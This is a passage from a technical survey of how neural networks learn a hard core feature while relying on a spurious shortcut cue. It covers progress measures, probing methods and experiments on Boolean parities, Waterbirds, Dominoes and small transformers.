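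This objection explains why accuracy can stay flat while the loss falls. Minority accuracy depends only on whether γ_c is larger than γ_s, so it jumps when γ_c overtakes γ_s, while minority loss changes gradually. To that extent, the core feature seems to arrive suddenly because progress is measured by accuracy.

The objection from Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain a flat loss, because loss is already a continuous measure. They assume that the loss falls smoothly, and they compare models of different sizes rather than one model at different points in training. They also stress that their results do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

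The arithmetic of the disjoint-PolyNet resembles the five-digit example, since v^k, like p⁵, is a product that stays small until its factors are large. But a researcher can score the five digits separately and can't do the same for the PolyNet's factors from its output, because the network multiplies them together first. More test data would help only late in the plateau. In the example with 1,000 irrelevant bits per block, distinguishing the network from guessing would take roughly 100 billion test examples after 75% of the time has passed, and about 280,000 after 99%.

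A flat loss can hide growth in practice too. Gopalani and Hu trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Between steps 50 and 150, its loss barely fell, but the share of its attention on the relevant numbers rose considerably. (Attention determines how much a transformer draws on each part of its input.) A threshold in the metric can't explain this plateau, because the loss itself was flat.

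Researchers have also found sudden changes in language models under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout training on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved only after the models' general training loss had dropped below a certain level. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

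*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared how models with different random seeds performed on addition problems. Their scores still fell into two clusters when the metric was the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This is weaker evidence against the objection, because that metric, though continuous, doesn't reflect improvement on any token except the worst. A jump in a continuous score counts against the threshold explanation, but it doesn't show whether anything was growing inside the model beforehand.

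## What a progress measure is and how the main ones are computed

A flat curve doesn't show whether anything is growing inside the network. To find out, researchers track a progress measure, which is a number computed from the network's internal state, over the course of training. On a shortcut plateau, the measure must also distinguish growth in the core feature from growth in the cue.

### Two definitions

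Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that is statistically dependent on the time left until the network has learned the task. The state includes the weights and, in some training algorithms, quantities such as a running average of past gradients.

Only a memoryless process, such as the random search described earlier, has no progress measure in this sense. A search for three relevant bits among 50 has 19,600 possible sets to choose from, and after a thousand failures it is still expected to take another 19,600 tries.

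Barak and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search is different. If the search goes through the sets in a fixed order, the expected number of remaining tries falls from about 9,800 at the start to about 4,800 after 10,000 failures. The step count is therefore a progress measure, although the search has only ruled out wrong sets and has no partial solution.

They needed the definition only to rule out a memoryless search and to explore how to quantify progress when loss and accuracy are flat, so a weak one was enough. They state that finding a progress measure is not further evidence that networks learn parities through the Fourier gap.

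Later work uses the term more narrowly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, defines a progress measure as a number that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, and can therefore track it before behaviour changes. Researchers typically work out how the finished network solves the task, derive a measure from that solution, and apply it to checkpoints (copies of the network saved earlier in training). Restricted and excluded loss, used in research on grokking, are measures of this kind.

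The step count of an exhaustive search doesn't qualify under the later definition, because no mechanism forms during the search. But that definition doesn't require a measure to help predict the finishing time, so a measure could rise smoothly in every run and still predict it no better than elapsed time does. The definition also depends on hindsight, so a measure derived from the final solution could miss a different solution that the network used along the way.

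Neither definition requires a measure to be specific to the core feature. The mechanism for the cue also forms gradually, so a measure that tracks only the cue could satisfy both.

### The Fourier gap of the current gradient

The Fourier gap shows how strongly the current gradient favours the relevant bits. For a neuron with weights w and an activation function with slope σ′, Barak and colleagues compute

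gᵢ = average of y × xᵢ × σ′(w·x)

for each bit i, and then

Γ = largest |gᵢ| on a relevant bit − largest |gᵢ| on an irrelevant bit

This is looser than their formal definition, which uses the smallest gradient on a relevant bit and so requires all relevant bits to stand out. A positive Γ here guarantees only that one of them does. In ten training runs with a single neuron that applies a sine function, Γ was positive at the start and grew during training, which their theory does not explain.

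To compute Γ, a researcher must know the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues averaged over all 2ⁿ inputs, about two million for 21 bits and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Γ also describes only the next step, not how far the weights have already moved.

When the data contain a cue, Γ can be misleading even if the average is exact. Qiu and colleagues derive the full gradient on each kind of bit at the start of training. The table applies their formulas to an illustrative case with 21-bit inputs, a cue of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10 and λ = 0.9. The neuron is a ReLU with starting weights of +1 or −1. Its gradients depend on whether the product of its starting weights on the core bits has the same sign as the product on the cue bits, which is true of half of all such neurons. The table shows gradient sizes in units of 0.0001.

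| Kind of bit | Products have the same sign | Products have opposite signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue | 38.30 | 35.89 |
| Core | 8.01 | 5.08 |
| Irrelevant | 5.34 | 7.75 |

If the cue bits count as irrelevant, Γ is strongly negative in both columns. Excluding them makes Γ positive in the first column, but it stays negative in the second, because the cue also affects the gradient on the other bits. The cue contributes 6.55 on every core and irrelevant bit, while the core parity contributes only 1.47 on core bits and 1.20 on irrelevant bits. These contributions add or partly cancel depending on their signs.

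Computing the gradient on balanced data removes the cue's contribution. That leaves 1.47 against 1.20, so Γ is positive for every neuron, but the gap is only 0.000027. Estimating it would take more than a billion random examples, so with 21 bits it takes less computation to go through all two million inputs.

Weighting each example by the network's error on it also removes the problem once the network has fitted the cue. The cue's contribution then cancels, as described earlier, and the training gradient favours the core bits over the irrelevant ones. The Fourier gap is therefore easier to interpret during the shortcut plateau than before it.

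### Weights on the core bits

A simpler measure compares the size of the weights on the relevant bits with the size of those on the irrelevant bits. It requires no data, but the researcher must know which bits are relevant, and each bit must have its own weight in the first layer. It doesn't apply directly to photographs, because no fixed set of pixels always contains the bird.

The comparison with irrelevant bits is essential when there is a cue. In the first column of the table, 6.55 of the 8.01 on each core bit comes from the cue, so more than 80% of the first movement in the core weights would be unrelated to the core parity. The cue gives the irrelevant weights the same push, so at the start of training the difference between the two groups is due to the core parity alone. Comparing the weights' signed changes from their starting values is best, because comparing sizes can give the wrong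 sign, as in the second column.

Averages over a whole layer can hide early progress, because different neurons tend to learn the relevant bits at different times. A neuron with large core weights may still barely affect the prediction, because its output weight may be close to zero. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and any bias while halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, so the size of a weight means little on its own.

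### Largest movement from the starting weights

Barak and colleagues also propose a measure that works without knowing the relevant bits:

ρ = largest |current weight − starting weight|

For a network with several neurons, the measure is the largest weight movement anywhere in the first layer. Computing it requires only the starting and current weights.

The argument for it is the random walk described earlier. If the gradient stays close to its starting value, the drift of the relevant weights eventually exceeds the batch noise, so the weight that has moved furthest should be a relevant one.

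Suppose the drift on a relevant weight is 0.0001 per step and the noise is 0.001. After 100 steps, drift and noise have each moved the weight by about 0.01, but the largest movement among 50 weights with no drift would be about 0.025. After 10,000 steps, drift has moved the relevant weight by 1, while the largest movement from noise alone would be about 0.25. In Barak and colleagues' experiments on parity without a cue, ρ was clearly distinguishable from the largest movement expected from noise alone while loss and accuracy were still flat. ρ also differed between learning the parity and training on noise.

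With a cue in the data, the weight that moves the furthest will probably belong to the cue. In the table, the gradient is larger for the cue bits than for the core bits by a factor of almost five or more. ρ would rise while the network learned the cue, and the core weights would not affect it until one of them had moved further than every cue weight. The weight norm, or overall size of the weights, has a similar problem because it combines the weights for both features. Attributing growth to the core feature requires a measure tied to that feature. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, since Barak and colleagues had no cue and Qiu and colleagues did not test either quantity as a measure of the core feature.

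Overall weight measures can also be unreliable for other reasons. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which networks trained without weight decay grokked modular addition while their weight norm increased, contrary to a well-known explanation of grokking in which the norm falls. They also repeated an experiment with two-layer networks, using five settings that controlled how strongly training reshaped the hidden features. Late in training, the total change in the weights ranked some of the settings in the wrong order.

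### The share of Fourier energy in the core parity

Another approach is to measure how much of the network's output consists of the core parity. Neither Barak and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues report this share as a progress measure, but it follows from the definition of a Fourier coefficient. The network's core coefficient is the average of h(x) × f_c(x) over uniformly random inputs, where h is the output. The squares of all the coefficients add up to the average of h(x)², so the core parity's share is

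core coefficient² / average of h(x)²

The calculation requires the formula for the core feature, but no knowledge of the network's internal structure.

For a network whose output is γ_s × cue + γ_c × core, the core feature's share is γ_c² / (γ_c² + γ_s²). In the earlier example with λ = 0.9, where the cue strength γ_s constantly readjusts, the share is 0.2%, 7% and 29% when γ_c is 0.1, 0.5 and 1. It reaches 50% just as the network begins to classify the minority examples correctly. The share therefore rises the whole time that balanced accuracy stays at 50%.

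The inputs must be balanced so that a network that uses only the cue has none of its energy in the core parity. On the training mix at λ = 0.9, the cue has a correlation of 0.8 with the core parity, so such a network would appear to have 0.8², or 64%, of its energy there.

The share can also rise because the cue weakens. If the core coefficient γ_c stays at 0.1 while γ_s falls from 2.20 to 1.10, the share rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. Reporting γ_c alongside the share lets readers distinguish this case from growth in the core feature.

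A harder problem is that the share depends on the output, so it is tiny early in training for the same reason the loss is flat. In the earlier example, where ten core weights have each reached 0.5, the share is about two ten-millionths. An exact average over all inputs could still detect a share this small, but the growth would be much clearer in the weights themselves.

### Decoded core correlation

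To compute the decoded core correlation, Qiu and colleagues keep the hidden layers fixed and replace the last layer with a new one. They fit the new layer to the core feature by logistic regression on balanced data, and then calculate

average of f_c(x) × sign of the new output

on balanced inputs. With the network's own last layer, the same formula gives the ordinary core correlation, the balanced score introduced earlier, on which 0 means chance.

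This method requires examples labelled with the core feature, including enough minority examples to make a balanced set. The cue doesn't predict the core feature on balanced data, so the new layer cannot score well by using the cue. The method doesn't require a formula for the feature or a list of relevant inputs, so it also works on photographs.

The measure can still miss early growth. If the hidden neurons have large weights on nine of the ten core bits and zero weight on the tenth, the decoded core correlation is 0 however well the new layer is trained, because no function of those nine bits correlates with the full parity. The measure also misses anything in the last hidden layer that a linear readout cannot extract, and anything that exists only in earlier layers.

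Decoded correlation can also overstate learning, because even random hidden neurons provide some information about the input. This matters less for parities of high degree. Barak and colleagues show that a linear readout from a fixed set of features cannot fit every parity of a given degree unless there are very many features or the readout weights are very large. There are 184,756 parities of ten bits among 20, and Qiu and colleagues' network has only 100 hidden neurons. For an easier core feature, or for photographs and a pretrained network, the decoded correlation could be high before training on the task begins.

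### Readable features and used features

A high decoded core correlation shows that a feature is readable, but not that the network uses it. The new last layer has its own weights, and the original one might give the feature almost no weight. Barez and colleagues give the same caution about probes in general, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal values. They add that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

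An untrained network of the same design is a useful baseline. If a probe does equally well on the trained and untrained networks, training has not made the feature any more readable. The probe should also be simple, because a sufficiently complex one can compute the feature itself. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

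Another check is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. They then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task

Low selectivity means that the probe's success may come from its own capacity to fit labels.

To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers can remove it and see what changes. In amnesic probing, they take the direction w that a linear probe uses and subtract the part of the internal values h that lies along it:

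new h = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) × w

The rest of the network then runs on the new values. If its performance gets worse, that is evidence it was using the information. If nothing changes, the network may still use the feature, because it could have a second copy or another route to the same answer. Barez and colleagues also warn that removal can be incomplete or damage other features, which makes the result harder to interpret.

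On a shortcut plateau, this test should be scored by loss rather than accuracy. Suppose γ_c is 1 and γ_s is 1.57 at λ = 0.9, as in the earlier table of losses. Removing the core feature leaves accuracy at 90%, because every prediction already followed the cue. But the loss on the training mix rises from 0.168 to 0.346, because the network was using the core feature to adjust its confidence.

Activation patching replaces part of the network's internal values instead of removing it. Researchers run the network on one input, copy the part of those values along the probe's direction, and insert it while the network processes another input. In the Boolean task, two inputs that differ in one core bit would make a good pair because they have opposite core parities but the same cue. If the inserted part moves the output towards the other label, the network uses the information in it.

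These checks do not show whether the core feature became readable because the network was learning it or because training made many features easier to read. A decoy feature of equal difficulty could help distinguish these explanations. In the Boolean task, the decoy could be the parity of ten irrelevant bits, which has the same degree as the core parity but no relation to the label. If both parities became equally readable, the growth would not be specific to the core feature. The input would need at least 24 bits to fit the core, the cue and a separate decoy. This control is a proposal by analogy with control tasks, not an established practice.

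### Measures that do not depend on the task

Most of these measures require a researcher to know what the core feature is. Chou and colleagues propose measures that require only the labels. They write the network as

output = W × φ(x)

where φ(x), the representation, is the set of values in the last hidden layer and W, the readout, is the last layer of weights. The representation and the readout can improve at different speeds, so Chou and colleagues measure them separately.

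Their main measure of the representation is the critical dimension. They group the representations into one cloud of points per label and project the clouds onto a random subspace. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions the subspace can have for a linear classifier to separate the clouds at least half the time. A lower value means that the labels are separable from many directions, not just one carefully chosen direction.

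One of their toy examples shows the difference. Two clouds lie side by side and can be stretched at right angles to the line between their centres. The best classifier ignores that direction, so stretching the clouds does not affect it. For one illustrative choice of distances, its accuracy is 97.7% at any width. Projecting the clouds onto a line at 45 degrees still gives about 98% if they are narrow, but only 58% if they are very wide. The critical dimension therefore rises as the clouds get wider, even though the best accuracy stays the same.

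They use three other kinds of measure:

- Four geometric measures describe the clouds' effective dimension and radius, and how closely their centres and their directions of variation align.
- A linear probe shows how well a new readout could do with the current representation. A large gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's own suggests that the existing readout is poorly adjusted.
- The alignment of the last layer's neural tangent kernel with the labels shows whether examples with the same label have similar representations. Under idealised conditions, including a fixed representation and a squared-error loss, it is proportional to how fast a new readout would start to reduce the loss, apart from a scaling factor.

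Chou and colleagues tested these measures on grokking in modular addition, the composition of permutations, and the parity of three bits out of 40. The critical dimension was falling before test accuracy began its late rise. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data, happened in this early period, depending on the task and network type. This means the representation was improving during the plateau, and the improvement could be detected without knowing the solution.

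They did not test a case with a shortcut, where using the labels alone could be misleading. In an illustrative calculation with their formula for two labels, a representation that contains only the cue, and none of the core feature, has an alignment of 0.64 on the training mix at λ = 0.9 and 0 on balanced data. Their linear probe has a similar weakness. They fit it on the same training examples as the network, so it could also learn the cue. Balanced data would solve both problems, but a researcher would have to know the cue to create it.

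Computing the alignment separately for the core feature and the cue might also help. Chou and colleagues made a similar split for a network trained on photographs, some of them wrongly labelled. Late in training, the alignment for the wrongly labelled training images rose above that for the correctly labelled ones, which they took as a sign that the wrong labels had come to dominate the readout's updates.

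Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are harder to interpret than measures built for a particular task. A larger weight on a core bit or a larger core coefficient identifies what the network is learning, but a lower critical dimension shows only that the labels have become easier to separate, not which feature separates them. The geometric measures add some detail. The alignment of the clouds' centres and the alignment of their directions of variation changed in opposite ways in transformers and in simpler networks trained on the same tasks. This suggests the two types of network separated the labels differently, but does not reveal which algorithm either one used. All four kinds of measure use only the last hidden layer, so they can miss a feature that is still forming in earlier layers.

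## What experiments with a spurious cue show about hidden growth

The clearest evidence that a hard feature develops while a network relies on a shortcut comes from the Boolean task. Qiu and colleagues compared a network's predictions with those of a new last layer fitted to the same hidden neurons. They used their 100-neuron network at λ = 0.9, with a cue of degree 4 and a core parity of degree 10. After every 10,000 training examples, they fitted the new layer on up to 2,000 balanced examples and tested it on up to 2,000 others.

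The network's output came to match the cue completely before the network had learned the core parity. The new last layer consistently gave a higher core correlation than the network's own last layer, especially early in training. The core parity was therefore readable before the network's output depended on it, so at least part of the feature's growth probably took place during the shortcut plateau.

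How far the decoded curve runs ahead is less clear. Qiu and colleagues plot both curves but don't state a lead time. They measured only once per block, so they could not have detected a lead shorter than one block. With 2,000 test examples, a decoded correlation below about 0.045 is hard to distinguish from chance, so the measure probably misses the earliest growth.

A new last layer should predict the core parity somewhat before the network itself classifies minority examples correctly. In the earlier example at λ = 0.9, the network gets no minority example right until the core strength reaches about 1.42. A new last layer only needs hidden neurons that carry the core parity, even if the old layer gives them little weight.

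Qiu and colleagues also measured how long the network took to reach a core correlation of 0.95. Easier cues caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the core parity slowed training. The cue's strength made little difference up to about λ = 0.8, but above that, training time rose steeply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core parity perfectly.

One of their explanations for this threshold is that the cue's gradient exceeds the core's only when λ is high enough. But in the earlier calculation for 21 bits, the cue's gradient was already larger at a λ of about 0.516. The slowdown factor 4λ(1 − λ) fits the threshold better, since it is still 0.64 at λ = 0.8 but falls to 0.04 at λ = 0.99.

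Eventual success depends on a constant supply of new data. When Qiu and colleagues used a fixed set of 20,000 examples, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the result depended heavily on the starting weights. A shortcut plateau can therefore last until the end of training.

### Core neurons beside cue neurons

Plots of individual neurons show where the core parity grows. In some neurons, the weights on the cue bits rise sharply early on and stay large. In others, this early spike doesn't occur, and the weights on the core bits slowly separate from the rest. These become the core neurons, while almost all the cue neurons continue to respond mainly to the cue.

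Qiu and colleagues give a partial explanation. In their idealised model, if each of a neuron's weights on the cue bits is larger than all its core weights combined, the cue bits determine whether the neuron is active, and its gradient on the core bits is zero. Such a neuron can no longer learn the core parity, so the growth depends on the other neurons.

A small network might therefore run out of free neurons. This could be why the XOR weights stayed small in LaBonte and Muthukumar's run with a 10% minority share, since their network had only ten neurons. But their task and training schedule were also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

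At high λ, the cue neurons don't disappear after the network learns the core parity. A new last layer could still recover the cue after long training, even with weight decay. The late improvement therefore comes from adding the core feature to the network, not from replacing the cue. At λ of about 0.6, the cue faded as the core feature grew.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data mostly turns off the cue neurons. In one parity network, the average last-layer weight fell from 0.97 to 0.01 for cue neurons and from 1.53 to 0.57 for core neurons.

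The evidence for separate neurons is weaker in image networks. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird layer relied on 135 neurons and the background layer on 72, with six in common. The network was a ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, so two random selections of those sizes would share about five. In their Dominoes network, the overlap was five neurons, compared with about three expected by chance. The two features use mostly different neurons, but the overlap is no smaller than random assignment would produce.

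### A hard feature that comes in steps

With another kind of function, Qiu and colleagues did not find a clean shortcut plateau at all. A staircase function of degree d adds up parities of increasing length,

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d

and returns +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. They used a cue of degree 7 and a core feature of degree 14, again at λ = 0.9. The network learned the two together, picking up the short terms of each function before the long ones.

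An illustrative calculation shows why. Every term in the core staircase, including the first, which is a single bit, has a correlation of about 0.21 with the label. Every term in the cue has a correlation of 0.31 with the cue, and therefore 0.8 × 0.31, or 0.25, with the label in the training data. The easiest part of the core feature therefore gives gradient descent almost as strong a signal as the easiest part of the cue. In the parity task, by contrast, the core bits correlate with the label only when all ten are combined.

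A network that had learned only the first core bit would score about 60% on balanced data, so balanced accuracy can reveal early progress on a staircase, although later terms may still grow undetected.

Qiu and colleagues confirmed the overlap in another way, with a harder cue of degree 10 and a fixed set of 60,000 examples. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that a network early in training gets the majority examples right and the minority wrong, so its mistakes identify the minority. This approach worked for the parities. For the harder staircase, the selected examples never matched the true minority well. Of the examples in at least one of the two groups, fewer than half were in both.

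Retraining the last layer also recovered less here. It raised the core correlation from 0.56 to 0.62, while a network trained without a useful cue reached 0.76. Most of the information needed to close that gap was therefore missing from the last hidden layer, at least in a form that a linear readout could use.

### What a new last layer recovers from image networks

Qiu and colleagues report that learning curves on Waterbirds, Dominoes and coloured MNIST, where the cue is the colour of a handwritten digit, resemble those on the Boolean tasks. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on coloured MNIST, a new last layer could extract the core feature almost as well as possible, even from networks that scored 0% on their worst group.

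They also found that a Waterbirds network's output is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the earlier formula, in which the cue and the core feature each add a term to the output.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) showed a ResNet-50 the full training image, the bird alone and the background alone every few epochs, and averaged the outputs over landbirds on land. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. These outputs measure how strongly the existing last layer responds to the bird, not how much information about the bird a newly trained last layer could extract. Cut-out images can also mislead because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, the empty part of an image may shift a network's output toward one of the labels.

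Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of how much a new last layer can recover, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on six data sets and then fitted new last layers on held-out data. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four of the data sets, where the held-out data were balanced.

| Data set | Core feature | Cue | Own last layer | New last layer |
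| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment | mention of a social or religious group | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 67.5% | 72.6% |

These scores come from the end of training. Izmailov and colleagues also tested earlier points and found that the length of training had only a small effect on the score after retraining the last layer. This can be consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that retraining helps most early on, because Qiu and colleagues measured the improvement over the network's own score. If the retrained score is high throughout, the improvement is largest when the network's own score is lowest. A retrained score that hardly changes is also a reason to doubt that there was much hidden growth.

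Recovery can be incomplete when the pictures are harder. Qiu and colleagues built a version of Dominoes in which the core feature was cat versus dog and the cue was truck versus car, with λ = 0.95. Retraining raised the core correlation from 0.375 to 0.55, which corresponds to a rise in balanced accuracy from about 69% to 78%. A network trained from scratch without a useful cue reached 0.70, or 85%.

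Retraining only the last layer can also underestimate what a network has learned. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key information before the last layer. When they fitted a classifier to selected features from all layers, accuracy in the worst group improved significantly on several standard tests.

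*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separately measures how much each block of layers contributes to learning the cue and to forgetting the core feature. Earlier blocks generally contributed more to learning the cue and later blocks more to the forgetting, although no single layer was responsible for either. Training with a shortcut can therefore erode a core feature as well as build one, and the erosion tends to occur close to where the decoded core correlation is measured.

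### How much was there before training?

A high decoded score shows progress only if the score was lower before training. Networks used on Waterbirds are usually pretrained on ImageNet, so the proper control is the same pretrained network with only a new last layer trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues ran this comparison, as did Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) in *Freeze then Train*.

Ye and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random, which they call core noise because it weakens the link between the bird and the label. They kept the background disagreeing with the label in 5% of cases, and tested on correct labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a new last layer. The "before" scores for Ye and colleagues are calculated from the changes they reported. They defined the groups by background only, so their scores are not comparable with those of Izmailov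 and colleagues.

| Experiment | Before training on Waterbirds | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Izmailov and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 92.9% | +4.7 |
| Izmailov and colleagues, ConvNeXt Large | 94.0% | 94.3% | +0.3 |
| Ye and colleagues, no core noise | 93.2% | 95.0% | +1.8 |
| Ye and colleagues, 10% core noise | 93.1% | 87.6% | −5.5 |

Very little of the apparent progress came from training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues' ordinary network scored 68.9% with its own last layer and 91.1% with a new one, a gap of about 22 points. But a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds already scored 88.2%. Chance is 50%, so about 89% of the trained network's advantage over chance with a new last layer was there at the start. For ConvNeXt Large, a more recent image network that had trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the share was over 99%. That larger version includes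 many of the same types of bird.

With noisy labels, training made the representation worse. The damage began at 6% core noise, just above the background's 5%. Ye and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, which divides its reliance between the two features according to how noisy they are. The core feature's share is

cue noise² / (core noise² + cue noise²)

where each noise is a standard deviation. The share is 1 when the core feature is free of noise, ½ when both are equally noisy, and ⅕ when the core feature is twice as noisy as the cue. If the share is small, a new last layer has to amplify the core feature to make up for it, and this amplifies noise from the cue as well.

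However, the noisy cases differ from the problem in the Boolean task. With 10% of the labels flipped, the bird matches the label in 90% of images and the background matches it in 95%, so the bird is no longer the more reliable feature. In the comparison without noise, which is the relevant one for hidden progress, training helped by 1.8 points.

Results on other data are more favourable. Izmailov and colleagues found that training improved the decoded score of every network they tried on CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays. On Dominoes, Ye and colleagues measured changes from +6.7 to −12 points, depending on the noise in each feature. These comparisons cover only the start and end of training, so they show whether the core feature grew or shrank, but not when.

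A pretrained network can already recognise most of the birds in Waterbirds, and Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained from random weights fail to learn the core feature there at all. Waterbirds is therefore a poor dataset for finding hidden growth.

Dominoes is a better test because Kirichenko and colleagues trained their networks from random weights, and an additional baseline confirmed that the networks had learned a meaningful representation of the core picture. Parities are an even better test, because a hundred random neurons are very unlikely to reveal one particular parity of ten bits.

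### Can a stronger shortcut help?

In Qiu and colleagues' Boolean tasks, a stronger cue slowed learning of the core feature. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a case where a stronger cue made success more likely. They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The core feature was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even.

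The training set had 16,384 fixed examples, and each run lasted 15,000 epochs, or 60,000 steps. Chou and Hoang tested minority accuracy on 2,048 new examples every 100 epochs, and counted a run as successful if it ever reached 100%. The table gives the share of the 30 runs in each setting that succeeded. A head is one of the parallel attention units in a transformer layer.

| Network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
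| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

At λ = 0.9, the two-layer networks first reached a shortcut plateau, with accuracy near 100% on majority examples and near 0% on minority examples. In the successful runs, minority accuracy then rose to 100%, sometimes after a few hundred epochs and sometimes after more than 10,000. The rise was abrupt in some runs and gradual in others. Almost all the one-layer networks stayed on the plateau until the end of training.

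Chou and Hoang attribute the late shift to what they call shortcut saturation. Once the network has fitted the cue, majority examples produce almost no gradient, while minority examples still produce a large one. They argue that this large minority gradient reorganises the network if it has enough capacity. As evidence, they report that at λ = 0.9 the minority gradient was about 9 to 17 times as large as the majority gradient in the network with one layer and one head and the network with two layers and two heads.

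Chou and Hoang measured the two gradients on test sets of equal size, but the training set has nine majority examples for every minority example, so these numbers don't show that minority examples dominate training. By the earlier calculation, a network that has fitted the cue has nine times as large an error on minority examples as on majority examples, so we would expect a gradient ratio of 9. The measured ratio in the one-layer, one-head networks was 8.8. Weighted by each group's share of the training data, the gradients have relative sizes of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 for the minority. They pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they mostly cancelled, which is consistent with these networks being stuck.

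The two-layer, two-head networks had a higher average ratio of 16.8, so minority examples may have dominated there. But that figure comes from the end of training, when 23 of the 30 runs had already succeeded, so it could be a result of the shift rather than its cause.

Another possible explanation is that the network learns part of the core feature by learning the cue. To use the cue, it must detect whether a number is odd or even, and the parity of the sum depends on whether each of the five numbers is odd or even. Chou and Hoang measured how well the heads encoded this property, on a scale with a maximum of 0.867. In successful two-layer, two-head networks at λ = 0.9, the score was already 0.80 when attention followed the cue most closely. At λ = 0.5, where the cue is useless, the score was only 0.29 at the corresponding point.

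This would also reconcile the result with the Boolean task, where the cue and the core parity use separate bits and learning one does not help the network learn the other. But it can't fully explain the result, because the stuck one-layer, one-head networks scored 0.74. Because the training set was fixed, networks at λ = 0.5 may also have failed because they memorised the examples.

Results from a variant with three labels are compatible with both explanations. The label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, and the cue was the remainder after dividing the first number by 3, which agrees with the label a third of the time by chance. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the cue agreed with 15% of the labels, in none at 33%, and in 90% at 50%. A cue that agrees with the label less often than chance is still informative, so it can produce unequal gradients and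 help the network learn about remainders.

The benefit of a second layer is less consistent. When the cue was the remainder of the largest number, a one-layer network did best, with 50% success, compared with 27% for the best two-layer network. Success could also be temporary. With stronger weight decay on the original task, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% at λ = 0.9, but only six stayed there.

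Chou and Hoang measured both the network's internals and its behaviour. In successful runs, attention moved away from the largest number, and the heads' encoding of odd and even came close to its maximum. They also looked for "robust" heads, meaning heads that improved accuracy on both majority and minority examples. At λ = 0.9, all 30 two-layer, two-head networks formed a robust head, on average around epoch 960, but seven never reached 100% minority accuracy. Chou and Hoang describe this evidence as correlational.

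The test for robust heads can't detect growth on a complete shortcut plateau, because a head passes only if switching it off lowers minority accuracy, which is already 0% there. Chou and Hoang also saved checkpoints only when minority accuracy had changed by ten percentage points, so a long flat stretch would leave few to examine. Their results show that a transformer can leave a shortcut plateau very late, but not whether the parity of the sum was becoming readable beforehand. Fitting a new last layer on balanced data at regular intervals could have tested that.

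## Transformers that pause on a partial solution

A transformer can spend much of its training on a solution that is correct but incomplete. When it learns to add numbers, for instance, it may get the leading digit right long before the others. A spurious cue, by contrast, gives wrong answers on minority examples, and researchers need a test set with a different mix of examples to measure how much the network relies on it. They can detect a partial solution with ordinary test data, either by scoring each part of the answer separately or by comparing the loss with the lowest achievable loss. But neither method shows whether the missing part is already developing inside the network.

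### Symbol counts before pair counts

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the odds of each symbol depend only on the one before it. Every training sequence came from a new chain with randomly chosen odds, so the network had to estimate those odds from the sequence itself, which was usually 100 symbols long.

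An easy strategy is to count how often each symbol has appeared so far. A better one is to count which symbols have followed the current symbol. If there are k possible symbols, the second strategy estimates the probability that j comes after i as

(times j has followed i + 1) / (times any symbol has followed i + k)

Suppose that in a chain of the symbols A and B, A follows A 90% of the time and follows B 40% of the time. A then makes up 80% of a long sequence. A model that uses only symbol counts always gives A a probability of 80%, which is right on average but too low after A and twice the true value after B. Its average loss is 0.50, compared with 0.39 for a model that uses pair counts and 0.69 for guessing.

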